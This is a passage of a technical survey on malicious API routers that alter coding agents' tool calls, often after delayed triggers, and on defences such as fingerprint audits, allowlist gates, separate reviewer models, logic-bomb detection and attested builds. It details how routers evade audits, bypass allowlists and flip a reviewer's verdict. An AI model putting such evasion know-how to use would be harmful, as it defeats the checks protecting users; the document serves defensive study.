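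Lock files stop an update from bringing in a backdoor, but they also keep one that is already there. A company that locked one of the malicious NuGet database packages in 2024 would still have had it installed on the trigger date.

Restricting a program's network access can contain a backdoor even if nobody has recognised it. SUNBURST could not operate on servers without internet access, and LiteLLM's malware could not have sent the data it collected to the attacker from a machine that allowed connections only to approved addresses. Blocking the email copies that postmark-mcp sent would have been harder, because the program was meant to send email.

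The last column of the table relies on hindsight. A company with thousands of programs can't rebuild each one in three places and read every update to every dependency. The Record reported that Mandia told Congress there is "no magical wand" for finding backdoors in trusted software. His company took Orion apart only after thousands of hours of other work had pointed to it.

### What the known cases leave out

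All seven cases involve software that was caught. The record leaves out software that stole without being detected and software that is still waiting to act, so these cases can't show how common delayed triggers are or what share of them a given check would find.

The known cases probably also make attackers look clumsier than they are. A warning message exposed event-stream, a half-second delay exposed XZ Utils, and a crash exposed LiteLLM. Suppose attackers plant 100 backdoors with noticeable side effects and 100 without, and people discover half of the first group but only 5% of the second. Of the 55 known cases, 50 (91%) would have noticeable side effects. A reader of those cases would conclude that most backdoors have noticeable side effects, when only half do and almost three quarters remain undiscovered.

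The other discoveries were less accidental. FireEye followed up a strange alert, while Koi and Socket were looking for malicious software. But these methods of discovery are also biased. SUNBURST was discovered after its operators broke into FireEye, a company that investigates break-ins, and a victim with fewer experts might have found nothing. Mandia said the other victims didn't know about the break-ins until somebody told them. Companies that sell scanning tools naturally report what their tools can find, and they have a commercial reason to publicise it.

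The recorded lengths of the clean periods are unreliable for a similar reason. If someone planted a trigger in 2024 and set it for 2030, it would be known today only if a person or a scanner had found it in the code. Cases with short waits have already had time to cause visible damage. The longest waits are therefore the most likely to be missing, and the recorded range, from two days to about five years, can't show how long patient attackers typically wait.

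These cases are also an imperfect guide to routers on somebody else's server. In all seven, the discoverers had the malicious software on a machine they controlled or could download a copy, so they could take it apart, compare it with an older version, or notice that it slowed their computer down. A customer of a remote router sees only the router's answers. If the operator's malware had the same bug as the malware in LiteLLM, the operator's machine would crash, and the customer would probably see nothing worse than a failed request.

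## Experiments with outside audits and client-side checks

A customer who can't inspect a router's internals can still study its answers from outside, or check each tool call before the agent runs it. Researchers have tested both approaches. Outside audits have become cheap and accurate at identifying which model is answering, but identifying the model doesn't show whether somebody altered a command. Checks on tool calls look for altered commands directly and don't depend on testing at the right moment, but in experiments they stopped anywhere from none to all of the harmful commands.

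### Identifying a model by its favourite numbers

Language models are bad at choosing at random. Told to pick a number, a model will favour some numbers over others, and different models have different favourites. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* uses these preferences as a fingerprint. Its method, distributional fingerprint auditing, works like this:

1. The auditor writes five questions that each offer a fixed set of options, such as letters, numbers or colours.
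2. The auditor sends each question 1,000 times to a trusted source of the advertised model, normally the provider's own service, and stores how often each option comes back.
3. The auditor sends each question 50 times to the suspect router, which makes 250 requests. A program sorts every answer into one of the options, or into a separate category if it fits none of them.
4. For each question, a chi-squared test compares the two sets of counts. It gives a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if both sources choose in the same way.
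5. A formula combines the five p-values into one, and the auditor flags the router if the result is 0.05 or less.

The formula in the last step is the Cauchy combination test:

*C* = (1/5) × the sum of tan(π(0.5 − *pⱼ*)) over the five questions

combined *p* = 0.5 − arctan(*C*)/π

A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to *C*, while one of 0.001 adds about 64. If one question gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005 and the auditor flags the router. A plain average of the five would be 0.4, which is too high to raise suspicion. The auditor can therefore still catch a router that recognises some of the questions and sends those to the genuine model, as long as it fails to recognise at least one question that separates the two models well.

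The paper tests 16 models. Each serves as the advertised model, with the other 15 as substitutes, which makes 240 pairs. For most pairs, the average combined p-value over 1,000 audits was between 0.001 and 0.0001. The hardest substitution to detect was Tencent's Hy3 answering in place of GLM-5.3, with an average of about 0.005. When the advertised model was answering, averages were around 0.5 to 0.6. For the four models whose costs the paper calculates, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit of those models cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents, after a one-time cost of 6 to 96 cents for the trusted answers.

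### How a tampering router passes

These questions involve no tools, so a tampering router has no command to alter. If it always uses the advertised model, its answers will show the expected preferences for numbers and colours, even if the 250 requests take it past a 50-request threshold.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, test something closer to an agent's work, which is how a model chooses tools. They offer it several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and compare its choices with those of a trusted copy. Using 20 such situations and 50 requests for each, they told apart all 630 pairs among 36 models. But the test records only the name of the chosen tool, so a router that changes *requests* to *reqeusts* inside a command would pass this test too.

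A router may also recognise the audit, since the same short question arriving 50 times from one account is easy to spot. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by their recall of obscure facts, recommends questions that resemble ordinary requests and are easy to replace. Wang and colleagues tested a related trick by training a small model to copy a larger one's tool choices in 48 situations. The copy passed on those 48 but failed on 12 new ones. They suggest that auditors keep some questions private and change them often.

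Private questions work against substitution because the operator can't prepare the right answers in advance. They are much less effective against a delayed trigger. A router whose trigger is an auto-approved session on a Go project doesn't need to detect tests, because it forwards everything else unchanged, including new questions.

### Why honest answers differ

Comparing a router's answers with the provider's is difficult because models vary their wording and because honest companies run the same model in different ways. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared different providers of the same model, and its test flagged 14 of 15 pairs. The paper attributes the flags to quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and to differences in the low-level code that does the arithmetic. A customer might care about these differences,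 but they are not attacks.

Instructions that a service adds to the request have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues tried three versions of the system message, the instructions that come before the user's request, on each of five models. They changed nothing else, so any substitution reported in the 15 comparisons would be a false positive. One established test of written answers gave ten false positives and another gave eight, while their own test of tool choices gave one. For three of the five models, a system message containing only a space was enough to cause a false positive in one of the established tests.

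Distributional fingerprinting can also fail an audit when the advertised model is answering. Its developers tested 26 changes to instructions and settings without replacing the model. DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of audits when told to answer directly or in lowercase, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% after any of the minor changes. A failed audit is therefore good evidence that something differs, but it doesn't reliably identify the difference.

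An auditor can use a more forgiving but less sensitive test. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for legitimate differences in how providers run a model. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services, and when a cheaper model supplied a tenth of the answers, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Those are good results for 200 requests costing under 16 cents. But if all 428 routers surveyed by Liu and colleagues had been honest, a 6.9% false-alarm rate would still have flagged about 30 of them, more than three times the number they caught injecting code.

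Comparing tool calls is harder still, because an agent's sessions can diverge. The agent may install a package in one run and write the same function from scratch in another, and each command's output affects the next request. After a few steps, the sessions may have hardly any commands in common.

Auditors can struggle to tell whether a suggested package is harmless. In the relay study by Wu and colleagues, two reviewers disagreed about three responses that suggested scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning package, for loading a standard practice dataset. The task didn't require the package, so it could in principle have been an unwanted addition. The reviewers eventually judged all three responses harmless, as they had judged seven similar suggestions earlier, one of which came from an official service. Without the official answers, they would have had less reason to be confident.

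### An audit aimed at triggers

An audit for delayed triggers would have to look like ordinary work and run for a long time. Researchers have tried most of the necessary steps separately, but none of the studies described here tests the whole procedure.

| Step | Reason | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same client, settings and kinds of project as in real work | A trigger tied to a tool, a keyword or a project can't fire if the test leaves that feature out | Liu and colleagues used a real coding agent and found the Rust-or-Go trigger, but with general tasks, not one customer's work |
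| Keep each account well beyond the usual test length | The router may count requests or check the account's age | The same survey found the 50-request trigger; nobody knows what length is enough |
| Vary the date, the hour and the approval mode, including in combination | The trigger may be a time window or a joined condition | Wu and colleagues repeated their tests after 11 to 18 days, without executing tools |
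| Run the returned tool calls in a sandbox | A harmful package can have an innocent name | Liu and colleagues did this for all 428 routers |
| Plant canary credentials, with a different one for each router | Silent copying leaves every answer unchanged | The survey found 17 routers whose traffic led to the use of a planted key |
| Run the same tasks directly through the provider | The direct runs show which packages and domains the genuine model tends to choose | Wu and colleagues did this for written code, but not for tool calls |
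| Repeat suspicious sessions, and later the whole audit | A single odd command may be the model's mistake, and a router can change | Repeated scans exposed Tor exits that attacked only some connections |

The order of the sessions can decide whether the audit succeeds. Suppose an auditor opens a new account and plans eight sessions of ten requests, one for each combination of two languages, two approval modes and two times of the week. If the router waits for 50 requests and then attacks only one of the eight combinations, the first five sessions will pass before the attack starts, and the auditor will catch it only if that combination is among the last three. The chance of that is 37.5% if the order is random. If the auditor first sends 50 requests of ordinary work, all eight sessions will take place after the backdoor becomes active. An account that the customer has used for months would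 be better still, because it also covers triggers based on account age.

The auditor can compare the packages each session installed, the domains it contacted, and the files it changed outside the project. This is more useful than a line-by-line comparison, because the sandboxed and direct sessions are unlikely to match exactly. If only the router's runs install a certain package or contact a certain domain, the auditor has something specific to investigate. The package or domain may be legitimate, but that is unlikely if its name is misspelt and was registered last month.

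When a suspicious command appears, the auditor should repeat the test from the same account, since a new account would restart any count the trigger relies on. Wu and colleagues advise users who see a difference to repeat the comparison under the same conditions before changing the configuration, and to keep the settings and responses. If the alteration recurs, the auditor can then change one feature at a time to learn what triggers it. If it never recurs, the saved response may be the only evidence.

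The auditor should keep watching the canary credentials for months after the audit, since one of the Tor password thieves waited 63 days. A different key for each session, as well as for each router, helps narrow down when the theft happened.

### Checking each tool call before it runs

Even a thorough audit can't rule out tampering that starts after the audit ends. A client-side check can still catch this tampering because it examines every tool call before execution, however long the router waits before it starts tampering.

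Checking only the format of a tool call catches almost none of the altered calls. Liu and colleagues built a malicious router and sent 1,000 tool-calling requests for each type of attack through four agent programs. According to Crosley, the altered calls arrived in a valid format 100% of the time for ordinary injection and 99.6% of the time when the router swapped a package name. These figures show only that the calls reached the client intact, and a permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped them.

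They then tested three defences that a client can use without the provider's help. An allowlist gate blocks shell commands that download from unapproved domains or install unapproved packages. Anomaly screening scores each tool call on features such as risky shell patterns and unusually random-looking text, and flags calls with high scores. The third is a log that nobody can alter afterwards.

| Check | Plain injection | Swapped package | Conditional delivery | Harmless commands stopped or flagged |
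|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist gate | 100% | 100% | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% |

Liu and colleagues tested the gate on 500 samples of each attack and 1,000 harmless commands, all generated by their own scripts. Every false alarm came from an installer downloading from a mirror (a copy of an official site) that was missing from the list. A customer could fix those by adding the mirrors to the list. The researchers did not test the gate on conditional delivery, but it checks each command separately and keeps no history, so the same command should get the same result on any day.

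The gate loses its perfect score when the attacker knows about it. It does not block a harmful file hosted on an approved domain, or an innocent-looking command that runs a script already on the machine. In a simple test, an attacker using this kind of workaround got past the gate in 100% of samples. The researchers call the gate the strongest control a client can adopt immediately, but don't consider it robust against an attacker who plans for it.

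Crosley points out that the study describes the gate in two ways, once as checking only domains and once as checking packages too. The difference matters because a gate that checks only domains would let through the misspelt *reqeusts*, which comes from the same trusted registry as the real package. The gate needs the list of packages to catch it.

Crosley's advice for Claude Code shows how a gate can fail without anyone noticing. Before each tool call, the client can run a hook, a small program supplied by the user. If the hook crashes or times out, Claude Code continues with its normal permission process, which in an auto-approved session means running the command. A mistyped file path in the settings also disables the gate without warning. He recommends that the hook refuse anything it can't interpret, and that the user confirm it ran on the first call.

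Anomaly screening did worse on conditional delivery than on plain injection. The check ignores timing, so the delay itself can't have lowered a command's score. The conditional samples probably contained less conspicuous commands, since their detection rate is almost the same as the rate for swapped packages. A one-letter change to a package name introduces very few of the suspicious patterns on which the score is based.

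The 6.7% false-alarm rate is also worse than it looks, because most commands are harmless. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands and the router has altered ten of them. At the table's rates for conditional delivery, screening would flag about five altered commands and 669 harmless ones, so a developer would have to check more than 130 alerts for each altered command found. With a stricter threshold of 1% false alarms, screening caught 43.5% of plain injections and almost none of the swapped packages. Liu and colleagues recommend using screening to decide what to review first.

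The log records each request and response, the router's address, details of the encrypted connection, and a hash, a short code that changes if anybody edits the stored response. An entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes, so 10,000 entries would take up about 13 megabytes. The log doesn't prevent attacks, but it helps customers investigate a delayed trigger. A customer who discovers a bad package in June can search the log for the first altered command and work out which machines and keys the attack exposed. Crosley advises removing passwords from the entries before saving them and keeping the log where the router can't reach it. The agent shouldn't be able to write there either, because a command from the router could then delete the log.

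### What coding agents stopped

Fu and colleagues tested these ideas on complete coding sessions. They recorded agents working on three real software repair tasks, then replayed the provider's answers through a router they controlled and inserted one harmful tool call at a random point in each run. Because the replayed answers never varied, the researchers could attribute any difference to the insertion. They wrote 400 harmful calls and used each one on all three tasks, giving 1,200 runs for each setting.

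The built-in settings of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked 0% of the harmful calls, both in the modes that run everything automatically and in several supposedly safer ones. Claude Code's plan mode, for example, is meant to be read-only, but it enforces this only by instructing the model. A router adds its command after the model has finished, so the instruction can't stop it. The researchers left out Claude Code's default mode because it relies on a person to approve actions. The 0% figure therefore doesn't apply to a user who reads each command before approving it, and neither this study nor the one by Liu and colleagues measured how often such a user would notice a harmful one.

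The developers would have had little reason to suspect anything from the finished work. In a test with Claude Code and four models, the task success rate fell by about one percentage point for two models and about seven for the other two.

Fu and colleagues then added two kinds of check to Claude Code. One was an allowlist of domains and packages. The other was a separate reviewer model that received a summary of the task and the recent tool calls and decided whether to allow the next call. The columns in this table are the four levels of tampering introduced at the start.

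| Check | Answer replaced | Call added | Text rewritten to match | Answer regenerated | Share of all blocks that hit harmless calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 34.9% | 44.1% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 30–44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro as reviewer | 64.4% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 39.8% | 21–26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash as reviewer | 62.1% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 9–14% |
| Kimi-2.7 Code as reviewer | 49.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% | 41–53% |
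| Qwen3.6-Plus as reviewer | 64.0% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 15–20% |

Three of the four reviewers did noticeably worse when the harmful call came with a plausible explanation, presumably because they were judging the explanation as well as the command. Of the 400 harmful calls, 49 never reached the reviewers because they were edits to existing files, which did not trigger a review in the experiments. In one run, a command to download and execute a remote script ran on the fourth turn of an ordinary bug fix without triggering a review.

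The last column of the table gives the share of blocked calls that were harmless, in an experiment where every run contained an attack. In ordinary use, attacks are rare, so nearly all blocks would be false alarms. The frequency of these false alarms matters more to a developer. When the router replaced the whole answer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocked 74 harmless calls in 1,200 runs, or about one for every 16 sessions. Kimi-2.7 Code blocked 416, or about one for every three. These counts cover only the calls before the insertion, so a complete session would probably have more.

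Nobody has reported how well the allowlist and a reviewer work together. Against a replaced answer, the allowlist blocked 34.9% of calls and the best reviewer blocked 64.4%. Together they would block between 64.4%, if the allowlist stops only calls the reviewer would also stop, and 99.3%, if the two never stop the same call. The combination would be worth testing because an allowlist takes few resources to run and checks for different things than a reviewer does.

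A check that misses half of all attacks can still deter an operator who wants to stay in business. By the reasoning in the theory section, a patient operator may refuse even a 0.5% daily risk of exposure. Attacking a customer whose gate stops half of the altered commands carries a far higher risk, provided the customer recognises the blocked command as an attack and reports it. If the customer dismisses it as another false alarm, the operator can try again. With a 50% chance of success each time, at least one of three independent attempts would get through 87.5% of the time.

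### Why two allowlists scored so differently

An allowlist blocked every attack in one study and less than half in the other, mainly because the studies tested different kinds of attacks. Every attack that Liu and colleagues used on their gate either fetched something from an unapproved domain or installed an unapproved package, the two things the gate checks for. The 400 calls by Fu and colleagues covered a wider range: 100 ran malicious code, 100 introduced bugs, 100 stole private data, and 100 attacked the software supply chain.

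Of those 400 calls, 277 were shell commands. The other 123 created or edited files, which an allowlist for domains and packages has no obvious way to judge. If the allowlist stopped none of those 123, it could have blocked at most 69% of all the calls, and it stopped between 44% and 64% of the shell commands. Some of the shell commands must also have done damage without using a new domain or package.

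The allowlist blocked 44.1% of calls when the router added 1 to the answer and about 31% when the router polished the wording, a gap too large to be chance in 1,200 runs. The allowlist ignores the text around a command, so how the router rewrites that text should hardly matter. Something else about the runs must have differed, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact figures.

Neither set of attacks came from real routers. The nine injecting routers in the survey are closer to what Liu and colleagues tested, but the survey counted only changed commands and dependencies, so it doesn't measure how often routers insert a subtle bug or edit a file. The 100% figure is a fair guide to how well a gate stops crude attacks, but the lower figures better indicate how much it leaves uncovered. Both studies assume that the user keeps the lists up to date.

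### A reviewer behind the same router

Several agents have a built-in review mode, in which a model checks a proposed action before the client runs it. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, these modes blocked nothing, while the separate reviewers blocked between 39% and 64%. A particularly important difference is that the built-in reviews went through the suspect router, whereas the separate reviewers used the providers' official addresses.

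If the client asks a reviewer model "is this command safe?" through the router, the router's operator can read the question and change the answer from "block" to "allow". Using a stronger reviewer doesn't help, because the operator can still change its verdict. The operator could also send the reviewer a harmless version of the command, which it would correctly approve. The experiments don't establish how much of the failure came from sending reviews through the router and how much from poor judgement by the reviewers.

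The reviewer therefore needs a separate path. A direct connection to a provider is the simplest, but a model running on the customer's own machine would also work. Customers who use a router because they can't reach any provider directly can use only a local model or a second router from a different reseller. The second router is a weaker choice because both resellers may buy from the same supplier, and a dishonest supplier could then alter both the command and the reviewer's verdict.

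## Searching the code for hidden triggers

If a company hosts its own router, an auditor can read the code and look for any path that lets the router misbehave, including paths that no test has taken. Outside tests only show whether it misbehaved in the sessions that somebody tried. The trigger date doesn't affect how easily the auditor can read the code, so a trigger set for 2030 is no harder to read than one set for tomorrow.

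### Working backwards from the delivered answer

The core of a simple router might look like this:

```
1  answer = send(request, provider)
2  if answer is an error:
3      answer = send(request, backup)
4  if the client uses another format:
5      answer = convert(answer)
6  for each filter in settings:
7      answer = filter(answer)
8  deliver(answer)
```

None of these lines is malicious. The auditor starts at line 8, where the answer leaves the router, and lists every earlier line that can change the answer, which are lines 1, 3, 5 and 7.

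Line 1 is safe if *provider* can only be the provider's real address. If the operator can enter any address there, the answer may come from another router. Line 3 has the same weakness, and an outside test would rarely reach it because it runs only when the provider fails. The auditor has to read the whole conversion function at line 5, because it takes each tool call apart and rebuilds it. The auditor can't approve line 7 from this code, because the filters are in the settings and a filter can do anything to an answer. The company could delete lines 6 and 7, or replace the open list with a fixed set of filters that the auditor has read.

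The auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger. If line 4 tested for a date or a 51st request instead of a format, searching backward would still lead to line 5. The auditor also has to trace changes to the request, since instructions added to it can affect the answer.

Listing every route through the program would be much harder. If the loop counts as either running or not, these eight lines allow eight routes. A program with 30 independent conditions would allow more than a billion. Researchers have therefore built tools to do part of the searching. Most were designed for Windows malware and Android apps, where analysts often have a suspicious program that behaves normally while they watch it.

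### Running the branches a program didn't take

*Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) describes a system that ran malware in an emulated Windows machine and labelled the data the malware read from outside, such as the time, files and network traffic. When the program reached a branch that depended on labelled data, the system saved a snapshot of the program's memory and let it continue. Before the program exited, the system restored the snapshot, changed the data to reverse the condition, and ran the other branch. For example, if a program quit because a certain file was missing, the system went back to that check and continued as if the file existed.

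When the system changes the date, it usually has to update every related value too, because the program may have copied the date elsewhere or used it in a calculation. Otherwise the program may crash or take a path that no real input could produce.

Of 308 malware samples, 172 used labelled data to choose a branch. Exploring the other branches increased code coverage by more than 10% for 151 of those samples, and more than tripled it for 43. The largest increase, about 3,400%, came from a worm that ran its payload only if its own file name contained a certain string. The method can also show that the Blaster worm launches an attack after 15 August, even if the analyst runs it on 1 January. The test allowed only 100 seconds per sample, and 42% of the samples still had unexplored paths when the time ran out.

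*Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware* (Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, 2007) describes MineSweeper, a tool that treats a program's inputs as unknowns in an equation. The paper's running example checks the day, hour, month and minute, and attacks a website only at 10:06 on 9 November. Each check adds a condition, and a solver finds a time that satisfies all four. MineSweeper then runs the program with that time so that the analyst can watch the attack. A tester who set the clock to a random minute of the year would have a one in 525,600 chance of seeing it.

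MineSweeper found all the known triggers in four programs: two email worms, a keylogger and a tool for flooding websites with traffic. It took between two and 28 minutes on each. The test was small, though, and covered only programs already known to be malicious. The analyst still had to decide which inputs to treat as unknowns.

That decision would matter for a router. The clock and the text of a request are obvious inputs to list, but an analyst could overlook a request counter because it is kept in memory and doesn't come from outside. If the counter weren't on the list, either system would reach the branch for the 51st request only after handling 50 requests.

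The solver can't handle some conditions, such as a comparison between a hash of the input and a stored value, because no practical method can recover the input from its hash. Brumley and colleagues suggest running the guarded code anyway, without knowing the trigger. That may be enough for a router, because the auditor mainly needs to know whether the code changes answers. It doesn't work if the code is encrypted, as event-stream's payload was, but an auditor can reject a router for containing encrypted code, since a router has no obvious need for any.

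### Suspicious conditions in Android apps

App stores have to look for triggers in programs that nobody suspects yet. *TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical navigation app for soldiers that finds the shortest route until a certain date and a long one afterwards. The app is supposed to read the phone's location and contact a server, so neither action looks wrong.

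The tool TriggerScope analyses an app without running it. It flags a condition that is true only in narrow circumstances, such as a comparison of the time with a fixed date, if the condition also controls an action from a list of sensitive ones. Its developers report a false-alarm rate of 0.38% on 9,582 apps from Google's store that they presumed harmless. The tool also found two previously unknown backdoors and detected all the malicious apps in a separate test set.

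*On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps* (Samhi and Bartel, 2021) reports an attempt to reproduce TriggerScope's results, which had made the problem look nearly solved. TriggerScope wasn't publicly available, so Samhi and Bartel rebuilt it from the published description and ran it on 508,122 apps. Their version finished analysing 80% of them and flagged 99,651 apps containing 522,300 suspicious conditions. About 98% of the conditions involved time.

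Samhi and Bartel also assembled 11,338 presumably harmless apps with the same properties as the original set. Their version of the tool finished analyzing 7,297 of them and flagged 3,099, or 42%. They report the rate as 27.3% because they divide by all 11,338 apps, including those the tool didn't finish. The original tool had flagged 35 apps in its own set. They then tried changes that might explain the gap.

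| Version of the detector | Harmless apps flagged, of those analysed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| As rebuilt | 3,099 of 7,297 (42.5%) | Nothing further |
| Without common libraries | 1,701 of 7,297 (23.3%) | Code that many apps share |
| With 130 sensitive actions instead of 12,755 | 956 of 8,285 (11.5%) | Most of the original list of actions |
| Without conditions on unknown values | 381 of 9,880 (3.9%) | Any trigger whose values the tool can't work out |
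| Only code in the app's own package | 31 of 10,133 (0.3%) | More than 93% of the code in some apps |

Only the last version matches the original rate, and an attacker could evade it by changing a package name. Samhi and Bartel also reached a similar rate by deleting random actions from the list, but only after deleting more than 90% of it. By then the tool missed 70% to 95% of a set of malicious apps. These figures overstate how many triggers it missed, because malicious apps without a trigger also counted as misses.

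The original tool may have used a filter that the paper doesn't mention. Samhi and Bartel asked but couldn't find out whether it did, and the original list of harmless apps is lost. Their version did find the same triggers in the three malicious apps that the TriggerScope team shared with them. The 0.38% figure may therefore be correct for the original tool, but nobody can now reproduce it by following the published method.

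Difuzer, the detector by Samhi and colleagues mentioned earlier, is designed to reduce false alarms by learning what normal conditions look like. It first traces whether information about the phone or its surroundings reaches a condition, then describes the condition and the code it controls with nine features, including the number of sensitive actions in the code and how much the two branches differ. A model trained on 10,000 conditions from harmless apps then flags any condition that looks unusual.

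In 10,000 malicious apps, this reduced the average number of conditions to check from 14.6 per app to 0.24, leaving 259 apps with at least one in the developer's own code. The researchers checked 102 of these apps by hand and judged the flagged code suspicious in all but one, which is the basis for Difuzer's advertised precision of 99%. Only 30 of the 102 contained a real logic bomb, so about 70% would be false alarms for an analyst looking only for logic bombs.

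That is much better than the rebuilt TriggerScope, which found real logic bombs in five of 102 apps it had flagged. Difuzer missed three of those five but found logic bombs in five other apps from the same group, so using both tools would catch more than using either alone. Difuzer also flagged 3.5% of harmless apps, which is no lower than its rate for malicious ones, so a flag by itself is hardly evidence that an app is malicious.

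### Why ordinary conditions look like triggers

Harmless programs contain many narrow conditions. Samhi and Bartel describe three examples that fit the detector's definition of a logic bomb. One app compares the date with a fixed number to check whether a 15-day trial has ended. Another vibrates the phone in a pattern when a text message contains the word "zebinjo", so that a student can receive exam answers from a friend. A widely used library for scanning bank cards keeps trying to open the camera until a time limit passes.

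The list of sensitive actions doesn't distinguish malicious code from harmless code either. The most common sensitive action in flagged code was displaying text on the screen.

A normal router also has many harmless conditions that depend on a count, a time or a client. It counts requests to enforce quotas, checks the clock to expire stored answers, and treats clients differently because they use different formats. A detector that flagged every such condition would flag most of a normal router's code.

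How much work these alarms create depends on how many programs somebody has to check. When Samhi and Bartel examined 200 apps by hand, they could locate malicious code in under two minutes on average with the tool's help. At two minutes each, the 99,651 flagged apps would take more than 3,300 hours. An app store can't do that for every batch of submissions, so it would have to tune the detector until it missed most triggers. A company auditing one router might have 50 flagged conditions, which somebody could read in an afternoon. Samhi and Bartel also conclude that the method is unsuitable for finding every logic bomb in a large collection, but useful for examining a single app.

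Router auditors also have the advantage that the forbidden result is easy to state: the client receives a different command from the one the provider sent. Android researchers have no general definition of what an app should not do, so they rely on lists of sensitive actions and models of usual behavior. A router auditor who starts from the forbidden result doesn't have to decide whether a condition looks suspicious. For example, a quota check that delays or refuses requests is acceptable unless it also leads to a rewritten command.

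Format conversion complicates this because it is supposed to change the bytes of the answer. The company can add a check that compares the tool's name and input before and after conversion and blocks the answer if they differ. The auditor then has to verify the check and make sure nothing changes the answer after it, which is easier than verifying every line of the converter.

Many routers are modified copies of the same few open-source programs. An auditor who has such a copy can compare it with the original and start with the differences. The original still needs an audit, but many companies could share that work.

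### Coding agents as auditors

Reading code this way is slow for people, and coding agents can now do some of it. Xie and colleagues tested this on AEGIS, their design for a router in which one small program handles all the plain text and passes requests and answers through unchanged. Separate code that never receives the text handles logins, billing and the choice of account.

In a test with ten planted violations of the rules this program must follow, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. Codex missed a mismatch in the destination's host and path, and a violation that let the operator's machine control the model named in the request. The destination mismatch is more worrying, since a router that sends requests to the wrong place may also get its answers from there. Neither coding agent flagged the clean version.

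The result is encouraging, but the test was small. By the formula used earlier for clean answers, an agent that finds ten out of ten could still miss up to 26% of similar violations. One clean program is also too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The planted faults were isolated, so the test doesn't show how well the agents would find a deliberately disguised backdoor. Xie and colleagues present the pilot as evidence that reviewing a small relay is practical, not as proof that such a review is complete.

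The program's small size probably helped a great deal. The audited part has 851 lines in five files, or 1,236 lines by a broader count. By the broader count, the most similar open-source gateway has 10,434 lines, and it converts formats and handles payments in the same protected program. To stop the audited part from growing unnoticed, the build fails if that part includes any code from the rest of the router.

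Xie and colleagues also tested the program with generated messages, including tool calls, unusual encodings and very large inputs, and checked that each came out unchanged. These tests are good at finding conversion mistakes, but they can miss a delayed trigger for the same reasons an outside audit can. Reading the code can reveal triggers that the tests miss, but because the problem is undecidable, no automatic reader can be right about every possible program.

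### When the audited code isn't what runs

The methods so far work only if the auditor has the code that the router is running, and customers of a hosted router usually don't. Most of the shadow APIs described earlier used OneAPI or NewAPI, whose source code is public, but an operator can edit a private copy without customers being able to tell. Customers could host the router themselves, but they would need an account with the model provider, which many of them can't get. The alternative is attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what code is running.

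Even a company that hosts its own router normally installs a compiled program, which may contain code that someone added after the source was written, as happened with SUNBURST. Such additions are detectable if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets a byte-for-byte identical file. The customer can then compile the audited source and compare a hash of the result with a hash of the distributed file. A mismatch means that the distributed file wasn't built from that source with the stated tools and settings. Many ordinary builds aren't reproducible, for example because the compiler records the time in the file.

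A match doesn't show that the source or the compiler is harmless. The customer also has to compile the same files that the auditor read, or the audit could miss a backdoor like the one in XZ Utils.

AEGIS adds a public log to this. For each release, the operator signs a statement listing the source, the build instructions and the resulting hash, and adds it to the log, which is meant only to grow. The customer's software accepts a release only if its statement is in the log and the log still contains everything it did at the last check. In tests, the software rejected a release that was missing from the log, one that didn't match its entry, and a log with a rewritten history. An operator who wanted to give one customer a special version would have to publish an entry for it where others could see it. Whoever runs the log could still show different histories to different customers, so outside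 observers need to compare the histories they receive.

Any update could add a hidden trigger. A lock file can hold back each new version until somebody has reviewed the changes. AEGIS keeps this work manageable because only changes to the small program require a new audit, and changes to billing or logins don't affect it. Customers who don't want to rebuild the program can accept any version signed with a key they trust, but they are then relying on whoever holds the key.

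Reading only the changed lines can mislead a reviewer. Suppose an update to the eight-line router lets the settings file load filters from a web address. The update changes only the code that reads settings, not lines 1 to 8, but somebody outside the company can now rewrite every answer. The reviewer should therefore repeat the backward search from line 8 after each update.

A clean router's behavior can also change without an update. Somebody with access to the settings could add a filter or point the backup address at another machine, and the program's hash would stay the same. Extension hooks, which let a company attach its own code to a router, carry the same risk. An audit that leaves out the settings and extensions therefore covers only part of what will run.

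The most reliable remedy is to remove the options. In AEGIS, the list of permitted destinations is part of the compiled program, so changing it changes the hash. The operator's machine can choose a destination by name from three valid combinations, but it can't supply an address. The program also keeps nothing in memory between requests. Xie and colleagues designed it that way to prevent attacks that restore old data, but it also means the program has no request count of its own to use as a trigger.

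Many companies need filters, for example to remove passwords from requests. They can audit each filter, record its hash, and configure the router not to start if a filter's hash isn't on record. For settings that must change while the router is running, such as a backup address, the company can require a second person to approve each change. It can also keep a dated history of what changed and who changed it, which should be stored where the router's administrators can't edit it. If the client's log shows that the first altered command arrived on 3 June, the company can look up which settings changed just before that date.

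## Signed responses and attested routers

The tests and audits described so far are meant to detect whether a router will alter an answer, but they don't prevent it from doing so. With other designs, the client rejects every altered answer or the operator has no way to produce one, so it doesn't matter what the trigger depends on or how long it stays dormant.

The provider can sign its answers so that the client can detect any change. Alternatively, the router's operator can run the part of the router that handles the text in an enclave, a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or change. This requires the operator's cooperation but not the provider's.

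### Signing what the agent executes

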